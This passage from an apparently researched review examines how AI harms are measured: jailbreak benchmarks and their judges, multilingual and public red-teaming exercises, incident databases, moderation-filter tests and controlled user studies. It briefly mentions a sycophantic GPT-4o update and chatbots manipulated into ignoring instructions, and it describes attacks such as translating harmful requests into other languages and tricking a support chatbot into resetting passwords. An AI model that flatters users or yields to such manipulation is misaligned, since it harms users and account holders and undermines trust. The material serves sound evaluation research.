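Requests can fail as tests because they aren't harmful. In a list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of the ten requests in the list's political category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The models in that study complied with between 31% and 52% of the whole list without any jailbreak, probably as much because of what was on the list as because of how the models behave.

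A judge can distort the comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. Imagine that two models each give 100 answers, of which exactly 50 are harmful, and that the judge gets 80 out of 100 right for each model. For one model it catches 45 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, which makes 60. For the other it catches 38 and wrongly flags 8, which makes 46. These are the rates in an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, 60% and 46% for two equally unsafe models. The general formula is

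reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

so researchers need to know both kinds of error for each model they compare. They rarely check.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Most of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed took their idea of harm from elsewhere, often from earlier work or from whatever program scored the answers. Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none.

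To see whether this matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight such evaluators on the same answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand, all from the same kind of attack, and found 4.2% harmful for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. Six of the evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier, however, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Which model a researcher reported as safer could therefore depend on the evaluator they used.

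Some of the differences came from errors. The moderation tool read the answers without the requests and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The classifier missed many pieces of fake news and fake reviews. Other differences came from the choice of cutoff. With one evaluator that gave scores from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

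Evaluators also disagreed in cases where it is hard to say who was right. When an attacker asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues explain many such disagreements by separating the question of whether the model did what the request asked from the question of whether the result could cause harm. Neither question fits the bromide case from ordinary use very well, because the man's request was innocent and the harm depended on what he did with the answer.

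Every evaluator still found that one of the two attacks in the study worked far better than the other. A gap of a few percentage points between two models is much less trustworthy, particularly when different evaluators produced the figures. The hand labels are also an imperfect standard, since they come from one person.

### A harm that is not on the list

Even a perfect judge can assess only the answers to questions that somebody asked. Gaikwad (2026) makes this point in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* to dispute a growing belief that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. In several studies, automated attackers found more weaknesses than people did, faster and more cheaply. Gaikwad accepts these results but thinks they show only that programs are better at searching a list that somebody has already written.

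The people who write lists of harms to test for choose harms they know about, which at present mostly means harms familiar to English speakers under American or British law. A test built from such a list will rarely turn up a harm that its writers left out. A better automated attacker doesn't help with this, because it only tries more ways of provoking the listed harms. Finding a missing harm usually takes somebody who knows the place where it occurs.

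Gaikwad gives persuasive examples from other fields of how this can happen. Cryptographers spent years proving that the mathematics behind secure systems was sound. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures, which the proofs didn't cover. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, a study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

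Gaikwad used a program to translate 100 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave the English and translated versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used another program to judge its answers. The copyright requests were left out because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even if it was willing to. None of the remaining 75 requests drew an unsafe answer in English. In the other five languages, they drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), 24 of them to requests that came with background material.

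Gaikwad calls this an existence proof, which seems fair. The translations and the judge could have introduced errors, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The statistical test treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 requests translated five times, so the result is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0013 suggests.

A bigger difficulty is that every request in the experiment was already on HarmBench's list, so the experiment doesn't test whether important harms are missing from that list. It does show that a model can pass in English and still fail in other languages. Gaikwad's better evidence for missing harms comes from other people's work. For example, tests with UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries written by 155 African experts, showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

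The Singapore exercise of 2026 had more mixed results across languages. IMDA sorted the attacks into four groups. In three of them, attackers succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, with the widest gap at 53% against 22%, so English safeguards don't carry over reliably to other languages. In the fourth group, though, attackers succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26% against 38%.

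Gaikwad agrees that it helps when developers add missing harms to the list after users run into them, but points out that this depends on who manages to report a failure and in which language. Gaikwad also names results that would count against the argument, such as an automated attacker working from an English-centred list and still finding local harms as often as local people do.

### Can the public widen the list?

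Another reply is to let more people search and give them more freedom. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report on how institutions and the public organise red teaming, discusses public participation as a way to put communities' own concerns at the centre. In 2024, DEF CON tried something close to a search without a list. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers invited reports of any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and 495 participants prepared 200 reports. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes the task as finding flaws that the model's documentation did not mention. The participants were still visitors to a hacking conference, however.

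Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public red-teaming exercises in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, on the grounds that companies' own teams favour the developers' categories of harm over those that users might come up with. The three exercises they describe, all from late 2024, are a useful test of whether public recruitment solves this problem.

The largest American exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Their three tasks were to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. If a participant had discovered that the travel adviser was rude about certain nationalities, that would have fallen outside the tasks. In the second exercise, a smaller group drawn from the best performers attacked office software under six risk categories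 taken from an existing list. They also had to assess how useful the list was, which gave them a chance to criticise it. In both exercises, the organisers recruited widely but decided which harms participants would look for.

The third exercise, in Singapore, did widen the list. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries met online before the testing began. The organisers gave them nine categories of bias, based on a benchmark written for English speakers in the United States. Indian participants asked to include caste and ranked it as their top concern. Vietnamese participants described a bias against younger people, whereas Western discussions of age bias usually concern older people. The organisers added a category for biases particular to one country, including any that had not come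 up in the discussions. That category accounted for about 127 (9.5%) of the 1,335 findings that the judges accepted at the in-person event.

That is good evidence against the strongest reading of Gaikwad's argument, but it also supports the argument itself fairly well. The missing harms could be found, but people from the countries concerned had to name them, and the organisers had to ask before settling the categories. Even then, everything on the list was a form of bias, because IMDA had chosen bias as the subject. Kennedy and colleagues report few results and don't compare the public's findings with what a company's own team would have found, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

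The Singapore testers also worked in an unusual way, because IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and to avoid attacks. One sample prompt came from an imaginary employee who was unsure about keeping a new colleague who might soon become pregnant. About 86% of the accepted findings took only one prompt, although the scoring encouraged this by giving three points for a finding that took one prompt and one point for a finding that took three. The testers were deliberately looking for failures, but their benign prompts turned up biases that somebody could easily meet at work without looking for them.

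## What incident databases record

The biases that the Singapore testers found could easily hurt somebody at work, but they would not normally appear in an incident database because they came from a test and had harmed nobody. An entry needs a real-world event, an alleged harm or near miss, and a published account. Researchers mostly use three such databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository ("AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies") and the OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards.

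### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and contained 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to its founder (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Contributors built part of the early collection by searching Google and reading promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the project's own history.

Anyone can now submit a news story or other public document through a web form, and editors check it before adding it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had contributed a single report while a handful had contributed hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

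The editors follow default rules that Atherton and McGregor (2026) revised in October in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor checks whether a source describes a specific event, whether it identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether anyone was harmed or narrowly escaped harm, and whether the evidence is good enough. The system counts as a cause if the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A fraud with a cloned voice qualifies, even though the software worked as designed, but a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme does not qualify if ordinary access controls were at fault.

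Editors can record a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A case where a bank employee stops the victim of a voice-clone scam from sending money can qualify, but one where a robot detects its own abnormal movements and shuts itself down usually doesn't. This rule is sensible for a collection of failures, but it excludes cases where the system's own safeguards work normally, so ten thousand people could try to jailbreak a chatbot and fail without adding anything to the database.

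Editors also normally leave out wrong answers that nobody relied on, errors confined to tests, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used against a real target. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft. Editors can record a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue by 2022. The London anthrax recipe would be an issue under the present rules. In practice, editors have been less strict. Mengesha and colleagues found safety tests among the entries on suicide and self-harm.

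Several reports can describe one incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. A separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a "variant". A coordinated propaganda campaign can be a single incident however many fake videos it includes. In March 2026 the database had 5,499 processed reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026).

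The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public, which its editors review. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news reports and group those that seem to concern the same event. It includes hazards as well as incidents. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition is broader.

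The three collections overlap, so getting a total requires merging them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the records of events from between January 2016 and early September 2026. They first joined records that shared an identification number or a link to the same article. A language model then read the OECD events that neither of the other collections covered and dropped those in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Next, software grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model split each group into separate incidents. The model was instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, because a duplicate does less damage than a lost incident.

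The combined total was 9,001 incidents. Of these, 2,872 came from the two hand-edited collections. The other 6,129, about two thirds, were only in the OECD's monitor, so a researcher who uses only the hand-edited collections would miss them. The total may include some duplicates because of the rule about doubtful cases.

### How much of it is deliberate

Li and colleagues examined all 499 incidents in the two hand-edited collections in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Two of the researchers read each incident and recorded the kind of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

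They used 14 categories to describe what had gone wrong and gave each incident as many as fitted. The most common by far was malicious use, in 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, appeared in 56 (11%). Only 19 incidents (about 4%) involved a system that misbehaved because of adversarial prompting, which includes jailbreaks. In 13, a safety feature failed or caused a new problem.

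Many of the other incidents involved neither an attacker nor an ordinary user whom the system had failed. In 86, the problem was how a developer had collected or used data, for example by copying people's work or personal details from the internet without permission. Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating or companies replacing human artists. In these cases the system may do exactly what its user wants, but other people object.

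Most of the victims had never used the system involved. The most common group of harms, which Li and colleagues call harms to autonomy, consisted largely of impersonation and affected someone other than the user in all but one case. When the people who used or supplied a system were harmed, the most frequent cause was hallucination. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most harm fell on the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because a deepfake, unlike a navigation system, usually has a target.

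One of the researchers' coding rules makes the harms look somewhat more certain than they are. When a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong. The rule should affect the recorded causes less, because the researchers could often tell what someone had done with a system without knowing how much harm resulted.

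Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar share of malicious use in their much larger collection. They had language models assign each of the 9,001 incidents to one of 24 types of risk, grouped into seven domains. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents (0.92 out of 1). The domain "malicious actors and misuse", which includes fraud, intimate deepfakes, political propaganda, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, accounted for 3,828 incidents, or 43%. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" accounted for 13%.

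Failures in ordinary use are spread over several domains, so these figures should not be read as 43% attacks and 13% failures. The 13% consists mainly of systems that performed a task badly, such as a car that crashed. A chatbot's false statement normally goes into a separate domain for misinformation, and discrimination, privacy violations and excessive trust in a system are also classified separately.

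### When only published conversations count

*RealHarm* (2025) covers a much narrower group of events and finds far less deliberate abuse. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at the AI testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news. They kept only failures of systems that take in text and answer in text. The exact conversation, or a large part of it, had to be public, with credible evidence such as a screenshot. The failure also had to be capable of harming the *deployer*, the organisation that offered the chatbot to the public.

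That left 68 conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues blamed flaws in the model for about 52 of them (76%), intentional abuse by the user for about 10 (15%) and technical flaws for about 6 (9%). Misinformation was the most common kind of failure, occurring in more than a third of the conversations. In about a tenth, the chatbot's answers did not follow from what the user had said, and in about another tenth, the user had got the chatbot to depart from its instructions.

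The researchers rated severity by how badly the incident affected the deployer. A "high" rating meant, for example, bad coverage in major international media, a large fall in the share price, or having to withdraw or urgently change the chatbot. "Medium" covered contained damage, such as criticism in the local press or refunds to a few customers. An incident was "low" if it caused the deployer no immediate trouble, even if a user had complained.

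Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases, and about a fifth of these were severe. Legal liability accounted for just over 10%. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. In one of them, a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Deployers made no operational change after 69% of the incidents, patched the system after 19%, and shut it down after 12%.

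These ratings don't measure how badly users suffered. A rude answer that made international news would score higher than bad advice that injured one person but got no publicity. The researchers chose this viewpoint to help companies assess their own risks. They also found that medium and high ratings were more common when users got a chatbot to ignore its instructions than when it gave irrelevant answers. That may be partly because people who trick a company's chatbot like to publish the result.

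### Would a filter have stopped them?

Le Jeune and colleagues then tested whether *moderation systems*, programs that scan conversations for harmful content, would have caught the 68 failures. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaved properly, and ran both versions through ten systems available at the time. A good system should flag the original but not the corrected one.

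| Moderation system | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
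| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |

The detection rates run from 10% to 76%, but the system with the highest rate also flagged 51% of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, but that figure is the share of its alarms that were false. The test was fairly lenient on systems that could not process a whole conversation, because it counted a detection if they flagged any single message, including one from the user.

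Most of these systems look for content such as hate, violence or sex. A polite chatbot reply that invents a refund policy contains none of these, and the systems have no reliable source to check its claims against. They also have no information about what a particular company wants its chatbot to avoid. This fits the finding that most of the 68 failures came from the model rather than from abuse.

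General-purpose language models did better as moderators. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the harmful conversations and 5 of the corrected ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 and 3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 and 2. They had an advantage because their instructions included a list of hazards that the researchers had drawn up from these same incidents, so it is less clear how well they would detect a new kind of failure. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

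### Why the shares disagree

Deliberate misuse accounts for 40% of incidents in one study, 15% in another and 43% in the third. The studies differ in too many ways to say which figure is right, but some of the reasons the figures vary are clear.

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to compare incidents with what companies tell investors, so they narrowed the 9,001 incidents to 1,901 that involved a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had suitable filings before and after. The share of malicious use fell from 43% to 8% in this smaller group, and the share of system safety rose from 13% to 30%. The coders and their instructions were the same. The main difference was that the records named no company or other organisation behind the AI system in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. A victim who receives a fake video of a celebrity usually can't tell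 whose software made it.

Only 219 of the 499 generative-AI incidents involved systems that produced text. Malicious use was the most common cause of incidents involving images, video and audio, largely because of deepfakes, while hallucination was prominent among text systems. *RealHarm* excludes deepfakes, which probably explains much of the gap between 40% and 15%.

Li and colleagues counted harm to anyone, including people who had never heard of the system, while *RealHarm* counts only harm that threatens the organisation behind the chatbot. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write letters that trick pensioners out of their money, the chatbot's owner may lose nothing and never learn of it.

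*RealHarm*'s requirement for a published conversation excludes still more incidents. A fraudster has no reason to post a record of the crime, while someone who gets a ridiculous answer from a customer-service chatbot may well post it for fun. The requirement also excludes some ordinary failures, such as the bromide poisoning, because the doctors never saw the conversation.

Researchers using different coding rules can classify the same event differently, which affects the shares they report. The table applies the three studies' rules to three examples.

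| Event | Study of 499 incidents | Study of 68 conversations | Study of 9,001 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief with cases that a chatbot invented | Hallucination and improper use | Model flaw, if somebody published the conversation and the chatbot's owner could suffer | One label, probably false information or overreliance |
| A criminal phones parents with a cloned voice | Malicious use | Excluded | Fraud, which belongs to malicious use |
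| Hackers persuade a support chatbot to give them other people's accounts | Malicious use and adversarial prompting | Intentional abuse, if somebody published the conversation | Security vulnerability, which does not belong to malicious use |

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting passwords for Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues could choose only one type of risk for the incident, and they classified it as an attack on an AI system. It is therefore not part of the 43%, even though the hackers plainly meant harm.

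### Malicious use without a reported jailbreak

Attackers often appear in incident databases, but these records mostly don't confirm what red teams find. A red team usually tests whether someone can get past a model's safeguards, whereas most recorded malicious use involves a person making a fake picture, voice or video and using it against somebody.

Li and colleagues counted 198 incidents with malicious use and 19 with adversarial prompting. An incident could belong to several categories, so the two groups may overlap. Even if all 19 also involved malicious use, 179 of the malicious incidents (90%) would have no adversarial prompting on record. If the 13 failures of safety features were all malicious too, and none overlapped with the 19, 166 malicious incidents (84%) would have neither on record.

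Some of these people had no safeguard to get around. Where Li and colleagues could identify the software used to make fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. People who run such a model on their own computer can often remove any restrictions it came with. In other cases, the request may have looked harmless. For example, the provider of a voice-copying tool can't easily tell whether a customer wants to narrate an audiobook or defraud somebody's parents.

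But the records can't show that jailbreaks were absent. Journalists learn about a fraud from the victim or the police, who see the fake video but rarely the prompts behind it. A criminal who jailbroke an image generator would normally leave the same evidence as one who didn't need to. The labels in the AI Incident Database are little help because, as Krawczyk and colleagues point out, fields such as the attacker's intent are optional and editors fill them in inconsistently.

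The 43% from Allmendinger and colleagues is ambiguous in another way. Their instructions place jailbreaks and prompt injection under security, separate from malicious use, but coders must first consider whether a person deliberately used AI to do harm. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its answer to attack a company, the coder would probably record a cyberattack, and the jailbreak would not appear in the statistics. Most of the malicious use in the databases has no reported jailbreak, but the true number of jailbreaks behind it is unknown.

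### What doesn't get in

An event becomes an entry only if somebody notices the harm and connects it with AI, a journalist or another writer finds it worth publishing, and, for the hand-edited databases, somebody submits the story. Richards and colleagues studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025 and found that almost all the reports were in English. They expect surprising and controversial events to have the best chance of being recorded, and think that harms nobody has yet clearly described are likely to be missing.

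The collection also reflects the interests of individual editors. It included seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, but it is a poor sign of how much attention an incident received. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

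Allmendinger and colleagues think the databases overrepresent incidents from large companies in the English-speaking world. If a bank's chatbot gives wrong answers in Bengali or Yoruba, there may be no reporter to write about it and no submitter to find the article. The OECD's automated collection doesn't remove this problem, because it also depends on the news.

Slow harm is also hard to record. Both hand-edited databases are organised around events, and AIAAIC's definition calls for a sudden one. Li and colleagues mention the gradual loss of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation as harms that may fall mainly on users but are unlikely to appear in the databases. If most harm to users builds up over months, while most fraud has a date and a police report, a database will understate harm to users relative to fraud. People also deliberately hide some uses of AI, such as unapproved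 use by employees or students.

Even the incidents that databases record can be listed long after the harm began. Where the records gave both dates, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed it. The middle half of these delays ran from 5 to 485 days. They could establish a start date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. The listing date may also differ from the date the entry went online. The OECD's monitor, for example, uses the publication date of the news story. An apparent drop in incidents in the most recent months may therefore mean only that news outlets have not yet reported some recent harms.

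No database counts total use. A hallucination usually has to cause trouble before anybody writes about it, while a deepfake of a politician may be news in itself. The 198 malicious incidents and 56 hallucinations therefore do not mean that malicious use is three or four times as common as hallucination.

### What companies disclose

Developers and deployers could fill many of these gaps because they have the conversations, complaints and usage figures, but they seldom publish them. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with SEC filings, the company involved had reported only 33 (1.7%) itself. That count covers only what companies told investors in those filings, so it would not include an apology in a blog post.

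Voluntary statements seem to be rare too. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began to mark official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports marked this way, but only five were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative, such as Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or a comment that a journalist had requested.

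McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, blames the law for much of this silence. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* points out that a careful written account of how a product hurt someone would help the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This might well make products safer, but it would not tell outsiders anything about the incidents.

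### What the law requires

Two laws require some companies to report incidents, though mostly not to the public. Under one of them, the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report them to the EU's AI Office (summarised in Mengesha et al.). Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, and the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

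California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but need not disclose them to the public. The bromide poisoning would fall far below the law's threshold. New York's RAISE Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027.

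McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. That may be the only politically realistic way to start. But the first official statistics would then cover attacks on AI systems, while records of harm from ordinary use would still depend on journalists, lawsuits and people who submit reports through a web form.

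## What controlled studies with people reveal

An incident database doesn't include a count of the people who used a chatbot without being harmed. In a controlled study, researchers recruit the users, so they know how many there are and can ask them all the same questions. They can also give some participants a chatbot and others only a search engine, then compare what the two groups decided, did or felt. From that comparison they can estimate the chatbot's average effect. A single case doesn't allow this, because nobody can know what the man with bromide poisoning would have eaten if he had never used ChatGPT.

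### Good answers and bad decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

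Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two of these scenarios as if they had the symptoms at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group that could use any source they normally would. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

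When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The gap between models and people was smaller for choosing what to do, with the models alone correct 56.3% of the time and the participants about 43%. Having a chatbot made no significant difference to that choice. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

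The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of all suggestions were correct. People chose among them only slightly better than chance.

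Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most of the conversations, but most participants did not identify one afterwards, a problem that judging only the chatbots' replies would have missed. Simulated patients did not reveal it either. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well users would do. In several cases, a model answered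 more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users did well on the matching scenario.

The participants had imaginary symptoms, felt no pain or fear, and received no treatment, so the trial measured decisions rather than injuries. All three models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but leave open whether the people using them will benefit.

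*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the electronic medical record with or without help from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show whether AI had a modest benefit or none. An independent review of adverse events found no sign of a safety problem.

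Patients in Kenya, unlike the British participants, had a trained person between them and the model. That person may have kept bad advice from reaching them, though the trial did not test this.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Controlled studies can also detect harms that develop slowly, which rarely appear in user reports or databases. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The study used GPT-4o and was published a month before the April 2025 update that made the model more sycophantic.

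The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how historical events shaped modern technology. This made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

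People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to nearly 28, and lonely people may talk more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but the adjustment can't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then turned to ChatGPT for company.

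Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could equally reflect the holidays or the season, as the researchers acknowledge.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy. For a given amount of daily use, people who talked with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Users are unlikely to report a conversation about something like the history of technology as harmful, so probably only a study with assigned groups would find this effect. The finding still needs to be replicated, because the researchers tested many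 combinations of voice, topic, daily use and outcome, and some would look significant by chance.

On average, participants used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day and began with very little emotional dependence on it. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for several hours every night. It was also too small to reliably detect rare, severe harms. If one user in 10,000 had a severe breakdown in a month, a group of 981 would have only about a 9% chance of including a case.

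### Obtaining a recipe and being able to use it

Uplift is the main thing to measure for malicious use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-team exercises rarely measure it, because they stop as soon as harmful content appears.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift with at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The uplift ratio is then

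U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the AI system made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given people a new ability.

The British medical trial had all three conditions, although its purpose was benign. The models working alone did far better than people, but the ratio was about 1 for choosing what to do and below 1 for naming a relevant medical condition, so a model's knowledge doesn't necessarily make its users more capable.

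Hong and colleagues tested something closer to misuse in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks.

Even if the anthrax recipe that the London red team obtained is correct, somebody using it would still have to get the materials, handle them properly, notice when a step has gone wrong and work out why. A chatbot can describe all of this, but a novice may not know which details to mention when asking for help, just as participants in the medical trial left out important symptoms. Testing whether a forbidden answer brings anybody closer to a weapon therefore requires people to attempt the laboratory work. Some other kinds of malicious use require little work beyond getting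 the AI's output. For example, a criminal who has made a convincing copy of somebody's voice needs little more than a telephone to use it.

The result is reassuring about novices and the models of that time, but a trial can find no significant difference even when AI help has a real effect. Consider a hypothetical trial in which 75 novices have AI help, 75 don't, and 5% of people succeed unaided. If AI help raised the success rate fivefold, to 25%, the trial would detect it about nine times in ten. If the help doubled the rate to 10%, the trial would detect it no more than about one time in five. How much a missed doubling matters depends on how dangerous the task is, and doubling the number of people who can make a pathogen would be alarming.

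Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to reverse some habits of behavioural science, where researchers usually try hardest to avoid false alarms. They recommend that a study be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Researchers who want to report that a model is safe should, in their view, test whether its effect lies within limits set beforehand. The existing studies they reviewed, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used measures of uplift that were not comparable.

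Researchers also can't ask participants to make a real weapon, so they use safer tasks that call for similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on such a task predict results on other, similar tasks. As an example of an acceptable standard, they say the prediction should explain more than 25% of the variation. That seems a low bar for decisions about biological weapons, since it could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

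### The ARIA pilot

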